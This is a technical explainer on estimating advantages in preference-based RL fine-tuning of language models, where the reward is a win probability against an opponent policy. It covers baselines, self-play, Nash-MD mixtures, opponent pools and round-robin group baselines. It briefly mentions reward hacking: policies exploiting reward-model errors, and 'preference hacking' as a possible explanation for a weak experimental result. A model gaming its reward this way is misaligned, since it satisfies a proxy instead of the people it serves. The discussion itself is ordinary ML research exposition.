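# Estimating advantages when the reinforcement learning reward is a win probability against an opponent policy

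## What a win-probability reward is, and what a critic normally does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Most versions turn those judgements into a numerical score for each response and train the model to produce high-scoring responses. Newer methods drop the score and instead reward a response with the probability that it wins a comparison against an opponent's response. With this reward, a much simpler number can often replace the critic, a second network whose predictions make training less noisy.

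Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides training after pretraining into three kinds. Instruction tuning teaches a model the question-and-answer format, preference fine-tuning works on style and other hard-to-quantify qualities, and reinforcement learning trains the model on tasks with checkable answers. Win-probability rewards belong to preference fine-tuning, where a comparison is often the only signal available.

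### The ordinary pipeline: one score per response

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 with supervised learning, then trained a reward model on people's comparisons of responses. Finally, it optimised the language model against that reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

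In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is a policy, π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. The reward model assigns each response a single number, r(x, y). To connect such numbers with comparisons, the pipeline relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability that y beats another response y' depend only on the difference between their scores:

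P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training picks the scores under which the recorded verdicts are most likely. The Bradley-Terry assumption is strong. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example in which A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. Bradley-Terry then forces A to beat C with probability 0.778, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5), regardless of how people judge A against C directly.

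The policy then maximises its expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, μ, which is the frozen starting model. The penalty is a coefficient times the KL divergence, which measures how much the policy's probability distribution differs from μ's. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy, and a policy optimised hard enough against it will raise its score by exploiting the model's errors.

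### The policy gradient and the critic

Write R(x, y) for the reward of a response and leave the KL penalty aside. The expected reward on a prompt is J = Σ π(y|x) R(x, y), summed over all responses. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

∇J = Σ ∇π(y|x) R(x, y) = E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)], with y sampled from π.

The policy gradient method samples a response, computes the direction in parameter space that makes the response more probable, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward. If all rewards are positive, every update favors the sampled response, even a bad one, and only the differences in update size show which responses are better. The average update over many samples is correct, but the update from any one sample is very noisy.

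The remedy is to subtract a baseline b(x), a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the response under evaluation. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

E[b(x) ∇log π(y|x)] = b(x) Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = b(x) Σ ∇π(y|x)

= b(x) ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0.

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves the general version for a sequence of actions, where the baseline may depend on anything that came before the current action. The natural baseline is the value, V(x) = E[R(x, y)], the average reward of the policy's own responses to the prompt. The reward minus the value is the advantage, A(x, y) = R(x, y) − V(x). It is positive for better-than-average responses and negative for worse ones, so each update pushes the probability of the former up and the latter down. Schulman and colleagues note that this choice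 gives almost the lowest possible variance, though nobody knows the value exactly.

In language-model training, a critic is a network that takes the prompt and the tokens written so far and learns to predict the reward of the finished response. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that the InstructGPT recipe initializes the critic from the reward model, which gives reinforcement learning a stable starting point.

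Besides supplying a baseline for each prompt, a critic can spread credit over the tokens of a response. If its prediction jumps after a token, that token gets the credit. In the estimator of Schulman and colleagues, the parameter λ sets how far to trust those jumps. At λ = 1 (with no discounting of later rewards), the advantage is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction, and the gradient is unbiased however poor the critic. At λ = 0, the advantage comes from the change between consecutive predictions, which lowers the variance but introduces bias unless the critic is exact. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance because more samples do not remove it, and training can settle on a solution that is not even locally optimal.

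### Replacing the score with a win probability

Now drop the reward model and keep a judge: a person, a trained preference model or a prompted language model that compares two responses. P(y ≻ y') is the probability that the judge prefers y to y' for the prompt in question. Choose an opponent ν, a distribution that supplies the responses to beat. The win rate of y is its preference probability averaged over the opponent's responses,

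P(y ≻ ν) = E[P(y ≻ y')], with y' sampled from ν,

and this win rate is the new reward. The rest of the machinery carries over by substitution:

- value: P(π ≻ ν), the win rate averaged over the policy's own responses;
- advantage: P(y ≻ ν) − P(π ≻ ν).

The baseline identity still holds, because its proof never used the form of the reward. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, add an assumption about the judge, antisymmetry: P(y ≻ y') = 1 − P(y' ≻ y). A response therefore beats itself with probability one half, and so does any policy. In self-play, where the opponent is the current policy, the value is known in advance to be 1/2 and nothing needs to predict it. (The opponent has to stay fixed while the program takes the gradient. P(π ≻ π) is 1/2 for every policy, so differentiating through both sides would give zero.)

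Against other opponents, the value is unknown and changes whenever the policy or the opponent changes. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out that when the reward changes between iterations, an algorithm must update the policy, the baseline and the reward online at the same time. They blame this for the poor scalability of earlier algorithms of this kind.

### Why give up the score

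The usual reason is that preferences can form a cycle. Munos and colleagues construct an example with three raters, each with a consistent ranking of responses A, B and C. From best to worst, one ranks them C, A, B, another B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. For a rater chosen at random, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for a similar cycle, a reward function would need to satisfy r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A) all at once, which is impossible.

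A table of preference probabilities has no such difficulty. Each entry is the probability that the row response beats the column response:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose the policy answers with A 60% of the time and with B and C 20% each. In self-play, the win rate of C is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.567. The same calculation gives 0.500 for A and 0.433 for B, so the value is 0.6 × 0.500 + 0.2 × 0.433 + 0.2 × 0.567 = 0.500, as antisymmetry requires. If only the opponent changes, to a reference policy that answers with B 60% of the time and with A and C 20% each, the value becomes 0.527.

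| Response | Win rate in self-play | Advantage in self-play | Win rate against the reference policy | Advantage against the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.567 | +0.040 |
| B | 0.433 | −0.067 | 0.500 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.567 | +0.067 | 0.433 | −0.093 |

Self-play makes C more likely because C beats the policy's most probable answer, but training against the reference policy makes C less likely because C loses to the reference policy's most probable answer.

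We can use the same numbers to measure how much a baseline reduces the variance of the gradient. Suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter for each of the three responses, and a softmax converts these parameters into probabilities. For C's parameter, the derivative of log π is 0.8 when the sampled response is C and −0.2 otherwise. The gradient samples average 0.013 with a standard deviation of 0.220 when they are weighted by the raw self-play win rates. Weighting them by the advantages instead keeps the average at 0.013 but lowers the standard deviation to 0.021. Subtracting one half therefore removes more than 99% of the variance, at least when the win rates are exact.

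Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores in a Bradley-Terry reward model reproduce each response's average win rate against the distribution that supplied the training pairs. For the responses in this table, a model fitted on pairs from the 60% A policy would therefore rank C highest, and one fitted on pairs from the reference policy would rank A highest. So a scalar reward also depends on an opponent, which is whatever produced the training data and stays fixed as the policy changes.

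### The preference game and its equilibrium

If the best response depends on the opponent, "the best policy" needs a definition. The one that Munos and colleagues use comes from game theory. Two players each choose a policy; one receives P(π ≻ π') and the other receives P(π' ≻ π). The payoffs always add up to 1, which makes this a two-player constant-sum game. The solution is the policy with the best worst case:

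maximise over π the minimum over π' of P(π ≻ π').

When both players use such a policy, neither gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium policy's worst-case win rate is exactly 1/2. For the cycle above, the equilibrium plays A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. Every response then has a win rate of 1/2, so all advantages and the policy gradient are zero. Swamy and colleagues prove that one can approach an equilibrium by training a single policy against itself, rather than two models against each other, and averaging the policies over the course of training.

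An equilibrium also behaves differently from a score maximiser when raters disagree. In another example from Munos and colleagues, one type of rater prefers response 2 to response 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and a third prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent on the other two pairs. The types make up 23.3%, 38.3% and 38.3% of the population, respectively. A Bradley-Terry model scores response 1 slightly higher than the others, so a policy that maximises this score with no KL penalty always plays response 1, even though response 2 beats it 61.7% of the time. The equilibrium plays responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 38.3%, 38.3% and 23.3%. A small shift in the population can flip the score maximiser from response 1 to response 2, while the equilibrium changes only slightly.

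It is less clear how often real preferences form cycles. Munos and colleagues call this a longstanding research question for individuals and rely more on the argument that cycles can arise when different people's preferences are combined. If Bradley-Terry does hold, much of the argument for the game no longer applies. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, for unrestricted policies, maximising the score and maximising the win rate against any opponent then lead to the same optimum. Munos and colleagues show that restrictions like those imposed by a strong KL penalty can make the two goals favour different policies, even with perfect Bradley-Terry preferences. In their example, the policy with the higher average score (0.73 against 0.69) loses the head-to-head comparison, though only by 49 to 50.

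Zhang and Ranganath give a different reason to care about win rates. They prove that win rates are the only measures of a model, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probability, that respect both the judge's preferences and how often prompts and responses occur. But in their experiments, methods that optimise win rates directly, among which they count ordinary RLHF, did worse than the theory would suggest because of difficulties with optimisation. How well optimisation succeeded predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. On this evidence, a good estimate of the advantage may matter more than the choice between maximising a score and playing a game against an opponent.

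### Three methods and what they cost

Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, applies a policy gradient to the preference probability minus one half, against an opponent that blends the current policy and the reference policy. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPPO, which samples several responses per prompt, estimates each one's win rate against the rest, and fits the change in each response's log-probability to its estimated win rate. Direct Nash Optimization, from Rosset and colleagues, also defines the reward as the win rate against the policy's own responses, but in practice trains on pairs of responses whose win rates differ widely.

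None of the three trains a critic, so their advantage estimates are noisier. A judge that returns only a win or a loss gives a reward of 0 or 1, with a standard deviation close to 0.5 in an even contest. The advantages in the worked example were no larger than 0.093, so a single comparison gives very little information about differences of that size.

The advantage also depends on the opponent. Changing only the opponent moved C's advantage from +0.067 to −0.093, so an advantage computed against one opponent may be the wrong training signal against another.

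Win probabilities can also require more judge calls. A reward model scores ten responses in ten evaluations, while SPPO in its simplest form compares all 45 distinct pairs for each prompt.

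## Choosing the opponent

Common opponents are the frozen reference policy, the current policy, a blend of the two, a moving average of the policy's past parameters, and a stored pool of past policies. The choice affects the computing resources each update needs, how much the policy can learn from a single comparison, and the final policy.

### How the opponent shapes the advantages

Changing the opponent reversed the sign of an advantage in the earlier cycle, and the reversal can be much larger. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.8. Response a has a win rate of 0.8 against an opponent that always answers with b, and 0.2 against one that always answers with c. If the policy gives each response a probability of one third, its value is 0.5 in both cases, so the advantage of a switches from +0.3 to −0.3. Both advantages are exact, so more samples would not remove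 the difference. Training against an opponent that always answers with b teaches the policy to answer with a, which loses to c 80% of the time.

The sign can change even without a cycle. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds, three responses have scores of 0, 2 and 4, and the policy again plays each a third of the time. The advantages are then:

| Opponent | Response with score 0 | Response with score 2 | Response with score 4 |
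|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays score 0 | −0.288 | +0.093 | +0.194 |
| Always plays score 2 | −0.381 | 0.000 | +0.381 |
| Always plays score 4 | −0.194 | −0.093 | +0.288 |
| Current policy | −0.288 | 0.000 | +0.288 |

A higher score always means a higher win rate, so the ranking is the same in every row, but the gaps between win rates change. Against the weakest opponent, the middle response wins 88% of the time and the top response 98%, so the middle response looks almost as good as the top one and training makes it more likely. The strongest opponent beats the lower two responses most of the time, so the middle response looks almost as bad as the bottom one and training makes it less likely.

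These differences can last until the end of training. When Zhang and Ranganath proved that every opponent leads to the same optimum under Bradley-Terry, they assumed no KL penalty. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, give the best policy against a fixed opponent ν when the penalty has coefficient τ:

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ ν)/τ).

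With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability, the top response ends up with a probability of 73% if the opponent always plays a response with score 0, and 97% if it always plays one with score 4.

A weak opponent also gives a weaker signal, a problem known as saturation. Under Bradley-Terry, a small increase in a response's score raises its win probability p by p(1 − p) times that increase. This factor is 0.25 in an even contest and 0.0475 at a 95% win rate, so adding 0.1 to the score raises the win rate by about 2.5 percentage points in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Single verdicts are less noisy at 95%, but detecting the same small improvement still takes about five times as many comparisons. The KL penalty does not shrink with the signal, so it can keep the policy from improving while there is still room to improve. An opponent that wins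 95% of the time is just as uninformative, because p(1 − p) is the same at 5% and 95%.

### The reference policy and the current policy

Training against the reference policy uses the least compute and memory. The frozen model is usually in memory already for the KL penalty, and because it never changes, developers can generate its responses once and reuse them throughout training. If optimisation succeeds, the result is the policy in the formula above with ν = μ, which Munos and colleagues call a best response to μ. They point out that another policy could still exploit it, as c exploits a in the cycle.

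In self-play, the policy is its own opponent, so no second model is needed and the other responses sampled for a prompt can serve as the opponent's responses. They must come from the current policy, because the opponent changes whenever the policy does. Some methods instead update the opponent only between rounds of training. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) describes SPPO as training the policy of round k + 1 on win rates against the policy of round k. *RSPO* (2025) treats SPPO, Direct Nash Optimization and the method of Swamy and colleagues as versions of one self-play algorithm.

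To say where self-play ends up, we need a version of the preference game that includes the KL penalty. Munos and colleagues define it as

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π', μ).

Each player pays for moving away from the reference policy and collects the other player's payment, so the payoffs still add up to 1. For any positive τ this regularised game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues show that self-play is stationary only at that equilibrium, where

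π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

This is the best-response formula with the policy as its own opponent.

Training may never reach a stationary point. Standard theory treats self-play as online mirror descent, in which each step raises the win rate against the current policy while a penalty limits how far the policy moves. Over T steps, the error of the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but the current policy may keep circling the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues did not expect the last policy to converge, even in the simplest setting, where the policy has a separate probability for each response.

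*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves a more favorable result. With high probability, the last policy of a simple self-play policy gradient converges, even when the policy has adjustable parameters instead of a separate probability for each response. Because the analysis also reveals a possible limit to the method's stability, the paper proposes Nash Prox, which places the self-play updates inside a proximal point method. Such methods solve a series of problems, each with a penalty for moving away from the previous solution.

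### Nash-MD's mixture

Nash-MD puts the opponent between the two policies by taking a geometric mixture:

π_β(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1−β) μ(y|x)^β / Z(x).

Setting β = 0 gives self-play and β = 1 gives the reference policy. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. An ordinary average of two policies could be sampled by picking one of the models at random and generating the whole response with it. The geometric mixture cannot be sampled this way, and computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible response.

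Munos and colleagues therefore mix the policy and the reference policy μ one token at a time. Both models take the prompt and the tokens so far as input and produce logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into next-token probabilities. They add 1 − β times the policy's logits to β times the reference policy's logits, apply the softmax, sample a token and repeat. This requires no additional stored model if μ is already in memory, but both models have to process every token of the opponent's response.

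The token-by-token shortcut does not sample from exactly the same distribution as the exact mixture. Suppose both models start a response with A or B with equal probability, and A always leads to the same ending. After B, the current policy chooses ending c 90% of the time and d 10% of the time, while the reference policy does the reverse. At β = 0.5, the exact mixture starts with A 62.5% of the time, because it gives less weight to the B responses, whose probabilities differ between the models. The shortcut starts with A only 50% of the time, because both models give the first token the same probabilities and the calculation ignores later differences. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work.

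Their convergence proof concerns a simpler algorithm with a separate probability for each response and exact win rates. At step t, with step size η_t, the algorithm does the following:

1. It forms the mixture with β = η_t τ.
2. It computes every response's win rate against that mixture.
3. It multiplies each response's probability under the mixture by exp(η_t × win rate) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

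With η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the policy after T steps satisfies

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)),

where π* is the equilibrium of the regularised game. Unlike the guarantee for online mirror descent, this bound applies to the last policy, so there is no need to keep the earlier ones. Online mirror descent uses the same penalty for moving away from the mixture but plays against the current policy. Playing against the mixture simplifies the proof, because the mixture beats itself exactly half the time and the equilibrium policy does at least that well against it in the regularised game. Each step therefore multiplies the remaining divergence by at most 1 − η_t τ and adds no more than 2η_t².

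The version for language models, Nash-MD-PG, moves the parameters along

∇log π(y|x) × [P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x))],

with y from the policy and y' from the mixture. (Against the mixture, one half only approximates the value.) Nash-MD-PG takes a single gradient step where the theoretical algorithm solves a whole optimisation problem, and it keeps β constant. In the theory, β equals 2/(t + 2), so it falls from 1 at the start to 0.125 by step 14 and 0.0002 by step 10,000. The theoretical opponent is therefore almost the current policy for most of a long run.

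Even for the theoretical algorithm, the bound is very loose at realistic settings. With the values from Munos and colleagues' experiment, τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, it limits the KL divergence to 12.5. Equilibrium responses could still be about 270,000 times less likely, on a geometric average, under the trained policy than under the equilibrium policy.

A constant β also changes what training converges to. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, at convergence, the equilibrium policy is the mixture, not the trained policy. The mixture is also the equilibrium of a game with a stronger penalty, τ/(1 − β). At τ = 0.008, the effective penalty is 0.009 for β = 0.125 and 0.032 for β = 0.75. Deploying the equilibrium policy would require keeping the reference model and mixing it with the trained policy.

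### Moving averages and pools of past policies

Nash-EMA-PG, the other method from Munos and colleagues, uses an exponential moving average of the policy's parameters θ as the opponent:

θ̄_t = (1 − β)θ_t + β θ̄_(t−1).

The opponent can be an exponential moving average of the policy's past parameters, which requires one extra copy of the model. With β = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates. The idea comes from fictitious play, a classical method in which each new policy is a best response to an equal mixture of all its predecessors. In a constant-sum game, that mixture converges to an equilibrium. The guarantee does not carry over to Nash-EMA-PG, which averages parameters rather than the probabilities they produce. Munos and colleagues rely on earlier deep-learning results suggesting that averaging parameters is a reasonable approximation.

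A stored pool of opponents avoids the approximation. Developers save checkpoints during training and draw one at random whenever they need an opponent's response. At two bytes per parameter, ten checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes of memory.

A guarantee for the average policy also doesn't determine which model to deploy. In the 0.8 cycle, a policy could keep moving from a to c to b and back to a. On average it would play each response a third of the time, which is the equilibrium, but at any given moment some response would beat it 80% of the time. To get the benefit of the guarantee, developers would have to deploy the whole pool of checkpoints and pick one at random for each response.

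Averaging policies takes much less memory when each policy is a short list of probabilities. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) do not change the model's parameters. Their Nash Mirror Descent algorithm samples N responses to a prompt, runs self-play over the probabilities of choosing each one, and returns the average of those probabilities, so it only has to store N running totals. They measure the result by its duality gap, which is the best win rate any opponent can achieve against the policy minus the policy's worst win rate. The gap is zero at equilibrium. They prove that, with enough samples and iterations, the gap is at most five times the product of two quantities that more self-play cannot reduce: the judge's error and a measure of how poorly the base model covers the possible responses.

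*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a pool of opponents in ordinary fine-tuning. The policy competes against several others at once, which can be its own earlier versions, while a penalty keeps it close to a reference model. The paper claims convergence guarantees and lower gradient variance. Averaging over several opponents should reduce noise, but it also takes more judge calls.

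### Keeping the gradient out of the opponent

A policy's win rate against itself is always 1/2, which is why the opponent has to stay fixed during differentiation. If the program differentiates both copies of π in P(π ≻ π), it gets two terms that cancel:

Σ ∇π(y) P(y ≻ π) + Σ ∇π(y') P(π ≻ y').

By antisymmetry, P(π ≻ y') = 1 − P(y' ≻ π). The changes in probability sum to zero, so the constant 1 drops out and the right-hand term is the negative of the left-hand term. The left-hand term improves the policy as a player, while the right-hand term weakens it as an opponent by the same amount.

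The usual remedy is a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as a constant during differentiation. Nash-MD needs one too, because its mixture contains the current policy. At the start of training, when π and μ are identical, differentiating through the mixture would leave only a fraction β of the correct gradient, or one eighth at β = 0.125. Omitting the stop-gradient could therefore look like slow learning rather than a complete failure.

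An update can still use both responses if it rewards each for its own chance of winning. Calandriello and colleagues do this in online IPO, which fits the difference between two responses' log-probabilities to the judge's preference. They sample both responses from the current policy and apply a stop-gradient to the sampling. The expected gradient then points in the same direction as in self-play.

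### The summarisation experiments

Munos and colleagues compared several of these opponents on summarizing Reddit posts. The models were small by current standards, with 770 million parameters in the policy and 3 billion in the preference model that judged responses during training. The preference model was trained on 92,820 human comparisons and matched about 78% of the human judgements in a test set. Every policy started from the same supervised model, which also served as μ, and trained for 10,000 steps. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then judged the finished policies against each other, with 2,000 comparisons per pair and a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

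| Opponent during training | Win rate over the reference policy | Win rate over the self-play model | Win rate over the best-response model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy (β = 0) | 98.3% | 50.0% | 78.9% |
| Mixture, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.2% | 83.7% |
| Mixture, β = 0.25 | 98.9% | 50.4% | 80.4% |
| Mixture, β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 54.5% | 81.3% |
| Mixture, β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 49.9% | 83.9% |
| Mixture, β = 0.625 | 98.2% | 45.1% | 79.0% |
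| Mixture, β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 31.0% | 65.8% |
| Reference policy (β = 1) | 94.3% | 21.1% | 50.0% |
| Moving average, β = 0.999 | 97.0% | 44.5% | 74.3% |
| Moving average, β = 0.9995 | 96.1% | 36.2% | 64.0% |

The mixture with β = 0.125 did best, beating the self-play model in 59.2% of comparisons and the best-response model in 83.7%. It also beat a conventional RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons, while the self-play model did so in 48.9%. At β = 0.25, the mixture tied the self-play model within the margin of error, although the mixtures with the next lower and higher values of β did better. The margin covers only the sampling of comparisons, so differences between training runs may explain some of this dip.

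The best-response model failed much more clearly. It had the lowest win rate over the reference policy of any trained model, even though it was trained only to beat that policy. Munos and colleagues suggest "preference hacking", in which the model exploits flaws in the preference model by overfitting to one opponent, but their other results make this doubtful. When they measured regularised preferences with the preference model used in training, the best-response model again scored lowest against the reference policy, at 0.933 compared with 0.981 for self-play. It was trained to maximise this score, so it should have scored highest if it had successfully exploited the preference model.

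Saturation fits better, because the factor p(1 − p) is only 0.054 at a 94.3% win rate. The best-response model may just have needed more training or different settings. The other weak results follow a similar pattern, with performance against self-play falling as β rises above 0.5 and the longer moving average doing worse than the more recent one.

Saturation cannot explain every disappointing result with a fixed opponent. Zhang and Ranganath reported optimisation difficulties when training against the initial model, even though their win rates never rose much above 70%, where the factor is still about 0.21.

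Munos and colleagues caution against reading their table as a ranking of methods. They wanted to show that the approach works in practice, and used the same settings for every method that trains against an opponent instead of tuning each one.

Calandriello and colleagues tuned each method by searching over five penalty coefficients. For the methods with a mixture, they also tried β = 0.125 and β = 0.25. They used policy and preference models of the same sizes and trained on news articles for up to 30,000 steps. They then repeated training with three random seeds and compared every pair of runs on 2,000 prompts. Online IPO uses self-play, while IPO-MD samples both responses from the mixture. Online IPO beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across pairs of runs, so the advantage of mixing had disappeared. Nash-MD-PG lost to online IPO 62.1% of the time and to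 IPO-MD 60.8% of the time.

In this comparison, the form of the update mattered more than the opponent. This weakens the case for the mixture as a general improvement over self-play, but it does not directly overturn the earlier result, because Calandriello and colleagues did not include a tuned self-play version of Nash-MD-PG.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) trained one agent to play a card game against its current policy and another against a pool of checkpoints saved earlier in the same run. The current-policy agent did better on all three evaluations, by 90.1% to 88.7%, 64.8% to 61.6% and 43.5% to 40.6%. The paper's explanation is that old checkpoints make mistakes the agent has already learned to exploit, so games against them waste part of the training budget. The gaps are small, and a card game has a definite winner, whereas a language-model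 judge may be inconsistent, so this is only modest evidence against using a pool for language models.

For a new fine-tuning run, the current policy is a sensible default opponent. It keeps contests close to even, where small improvements are easiest to detect, and needs no additional model. A small β is worth trying if the reference policy is already in memory, but the value is known to be 1/2 only when the opponent is the current policy.

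## Setting the baseline without a critic

In self-play, the value is one half for every prompt because both responses, y and y', come from the same distribution. Swapping their names leaves the average preference probability unchanged, and antisymmetry does the rest:

E[P(y ≻ y')] = E[P(y' ≻ y)] = 1 − E[P(y ≻ y')].

The only number that equals one minus itself is 1/2.

The argument holds regardless of how hard the prompt is, how good the policy is or whether the judge's preferences form a cycle. In conventional RLHF, a critic has to learn which prompts earn higher scores, and relearn this as the policy improves. In self-play, any improvement also strengthens the opponent, so the value stays the same. This holds only for whole responses. Partway through a response, the chance of winning can be anything from 0 to 1, and predicting it would still require a critic.

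Munos and colleagues subtract one half whatever the opponent, including the mixture and the moving average.

### When the value is not one half

Against other opponents, one half is still a legitimate baseline, but it removes less noise. For a reward R with value V and a baseline b, the mean squared advantage is

E[(R − b)²] = Var(R) + (V − b)².

The second term is the price of using the wrong baseline. (The noise in the gradient also depends on ∇log π, but the mean squared advantage is a good guide to its size.)

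Suppose the judge returns a single win or loss, and the policy beats the frozen reference policy 95% of the time. With a baseline of 0.5, a win has an advantage of +0.5 and a loss −0.5, so the mean squared advantage is 0.25. With a baseline of 0.95, a win has an advantage of +0.05 and a loss −0.95, so the mean squared advantage falls to 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475.

| Policy's win rate | Mean squared advantage, baseline 0.5 | Mean squared advantage, baseline equal to the win rate | Ratio |
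|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 25 |

A baseline of one half therefore works well when the trained policy and its opponent are closely matched, which is probably true of Nash-MD's mixture when β is small. It works badly against a reference policy that the trained policy beats far more than half the time.

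A baseline of one half inflates the mean squared advantage even more when the judge returns probabilities instead of votes. If those probabilities average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean squared advantage is 0.0025 with a baseline of 0.95 and 0.205 with a baseline of one half, which is 82 times as large. Besides saturation, this may be another reason why the model that Munos and colleagues trained against the reference policy did so poorly.

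A running average of recent win rates is often a good enough baseline without a critic. Suppose the policy wins 99% of the time on half the prompts and 91% on the other half. A single baseline of 0.95 gives a mean squared advantage of 0.0475, and using each prompt's true win rate instead lowers it only to 0.0459. Prompt-level baselines matter more when win rates vary widely. If the policy wins 100% of the time on half the prompts and 50% on the rest, they reduce the mean squared advantage by a third, from 0.1875 to 0.125.

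A KL penalty also moves the value, even in self-play. If the reward includes the penalty, it becomes

R = P(y ≻ y') − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)),

and its average over the policy's responses is 1/2 − τ KL(π, μ). With τ = 0.008 and a divergence of 25, the value is 0.3. It also differs between prompts, because the policy moves further from the reference policy on some prompts than on others.

In the regularised game the value is still one half, because each player's penalty is added to the other's payoff. The policy gradient formula omits this added term. The term depends only on the opponent's response, so it could be part of the baseline, but a single response gives a noisy estimate of the divergence. Including it reduces noise in the gradient only if the standard deviation of the log-ratio is smaller than the divergence.

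### Group baselines

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, samples K responses to each prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. RLOO is similar, but its baseline for each response is the mean reward of the other K − 1. When the rewards come from a reward model, both baselines estimate the prompt's expected reward, which is unknown in advance. When the rewards are win rates from a round robin, in which the judge compares every response in the group with every other, the group's mean is always one half, so neither baseline improves on a constant baseline of one half.

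Let v_ij be the result for response i against response j, either a vote or a probability, with v_ij + v_ji = 1. The win rate of response i within its group is

ŵ_i = (1/(K − 1)) Σ v_ij, summed over the other responses j.

Each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs adds 1 to the sum of the results. Dividing that sum by K − 1 gives the sum of the win rates, which is K/2, so their mean is exactly 1/2. This is true of every group, even if the judge answers at random, so subtracting the group mean is the same as subtracting 1/2.

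The leave-one-out baseline for response i is (K/2 − ŵ_i)/(K − 1), which gives

ŵ_i − (K/2 − ŵ_i)/(K − 1) = (K/(K − 1)) × (ŵ_i − 1/2).

For example, suppose four responses win three, two, one and none of their comparisons:

| Wins | Win rate | Advantage with group mean or one half | Leave-one-out baseline | Advantage with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | +0.500 | 0.333 | +0.667 |
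| 2 | 0.667 | +0.167 | 0.444 | +0.222 |
| 1 | 0.333 | −0.167 | 0.556 | −0.222 |
| 0 | 0.000 | −0.500 | 0.667 | −0.667 |

Every advantage in the last column is 4/3 times the corresponding advantage in the third column. The factor would be 2 with two responses and 1.14 with eight, and it acts like a higher learning rate.

With an ordinary reward, the leave-one-out baseline gives the correct gradient on average, while the group-mean baseline multiplies it by (K − 1)/K. With round-robin win rates, the group mean is one half, and subtracting it gives the correct gradient on average because the expected value of ŵ_i for a given response is its true win rate against the policy. The leave-one-out baseline makes the gradient too large in this case.

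### What breaks the sum

The sum of K/2 depends on the two results for each pair adding up to 1, which may not hold if the judge has a position bias. Suppose the judge adds 0.1 to the win probability of whichever response appears first. If developers run each comparison in both orders and score each response by the call in which it came first, the two results add up to 1.2 and the group mean is 0.6. Subtracting the group mean removes the extra 0.1 from every response, whereas subtracting one half leaves it in.

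If developers instead make one call per pair and give the second response one minus the first's score, the win rates again sum to K/2, but the bias remains. A correct sum therefore doesn't show that the judge is unbiased. A response that comes first in all its comparisons has a win rate 0.1 too high, and one that always comes second has a win rate 0.1 too low. If the order is unrelated to the content, these errors add noise but don't favour any kind of response. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this kind of bias but requires a second call per pair.

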